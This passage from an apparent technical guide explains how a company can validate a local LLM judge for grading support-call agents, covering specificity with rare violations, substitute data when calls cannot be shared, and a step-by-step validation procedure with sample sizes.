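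When violations are rare, as in a safety check, the accuracy of the measured violation rate depends mostly on specificity, the share of compliant calls that the judge correctly passes. Suppose the agent reveals another customer's details in 1 call out of 500. In 10,000 calls, the example judge catches 16 of the 20 violations and wrongly flags 998 other calls. The measured violation rate is therefore about 10%, when the true rate is 0.2%.

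It is hard to show that a judge is good enough for this job. For the company to be 95% confident that the judge catches at least 95% of violations, the judge has to catch all 59 violations in a test set of 59. If 1 call in 500 contains a violation, the company would have to label about 29,500 randomly sampled calls to find that many, so it will have to write violations itself or collect them from complaints. It should still have people review a random sample of unflagged calls, because real violations may not look like the ones it wrote.

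### When the closed judge can't see the data

If a company can't send its calls to a closed judge, it can't measure how often a local judge agrees with the closed one on them. It can only measure agreement on other data and decide how much to trust the result.

Public data is the cheapest substitute. The support company could run any number of closed judges on Confetti, the dataset Laskar and colleagues used. But a judge's quality varies a lot between tasks, and public conversations are usually tidier than real phone calls. The company can partly check whether this matters by running two local judges on both the public data and its own calls. If they agree on 84% of the public items but only 72% of the real calls, the real calls are probably harder to judge, and agreement with a closed judge would probably fall too. Similar rates on both sets would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that the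 closed judge behaves the same way on both.

Synthetic calls can be much closer to the company's work, since they can use its own tools and policies. The company can also plant mistakes, such as a search for the wrong city, so it knows the right verdict in advance and can test accuracy as well as agreement. However, a language model tends to write callers who explain themselves clearly, and the planted mistakes are limited to those somebody thought of. The company should generate these calls from scratch, because a model that paraphrases real transcripts may copy private details into them.

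Redacted calls keep the real conversations but may remove details the judge has to check. The company can measure how redaction affects verdicts in-house by running the local judge on the same calls before and after redaction. If the verdict changes on 10% of them, redaction has changed the task, so agreement on the redacted calls is a poor guide to agreement on the originals.

Some callers may consent to sharing their calls, but those who do probably have less sensitive problems than those who refuse. If the restriction comes from a hotel chain's contract, the chain has to agree as well. Staff could instead play customers with invented bookings, which gives real speech without private data, though staff know how the system works, unlike real callers.

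The remaining option is for people inside the company to label real calls. If three supervisors each label 300 calls at three minutes per call, the work takes 45 hours in total. The company can then measure the local judge's sensitivity and specificity on its own calls. It no longer needs the closed judge as a reference, because agreement with that judge is only a substitute for these labels. If the company can do only one kind of validation, it should choose this one.

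Closed judges are still useful on data that can be shared, where their agreement with each other sets an upper limit on how closely a local judge could be expected to match them.

### A validation procedure

The sample sizes below suit a support company that grades calls as pass or fail and has a moderate failure rate.

1. Decide what the verdicts are for and what size of difference matters, then calculate the J that this requires. Choose a simple scale. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* describes an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4's scores from 1 to 10 separated answers into only three levels of quality.

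2. Have three people label the same 100 real calls without seeing each other's verdicts. If their alpha is below 0.2, stop and rewrite the instructions. If it is higher but they still disagree often, discuss the disputed calls before labelling more.

3. Extend the set to about 300 random calls, then add failures until it includes at least 100. At a specificity of 0.8, 100 failures give a margin of error of about 8 points. Find the extra failures through complaints or a deliberately weakened agent. Don't pick them from the calls that the judge failed, because that leaves out the failures it misses and makes its specificity look too high.

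4. Use half of the labelled calls to choose the model and adjust the prompt, and test the final version once on the other half. Count unreadable replies as errors. Compare the judge's J with the one from the first step, and run one of the two annotator tests to see how it compares with a supervisor.

5. If the judge compares pairs, run at least 300 real pairs in both orders. In Han and Kim's study, five closed judges gave consistent verdicts in both orders on 79% to 89% of pairs, so a local judge well below that range has a problem. Repeat some of the prompts as well, with response caching switched off so that the software can't return a stored answer.

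6. Run the local judge and two closed judges from different developers on about 700 shareable items, which gives a margin of about 3 points. Compare the local judge's agreement with each closed judge to the agreement between the two closed ones. If the local judge falls well short, use items with known answers to find out which judge is wrong.

7. Rerun the labelled set after any change to the weights, quantisation, serving software or prompt, and count how many verdicts flip in each direction. The stored set can't show whether the calls themselves have changed. After a new version of the agent or a new kind of customer, have people label another 100 fresh calls and measure the error rates again.
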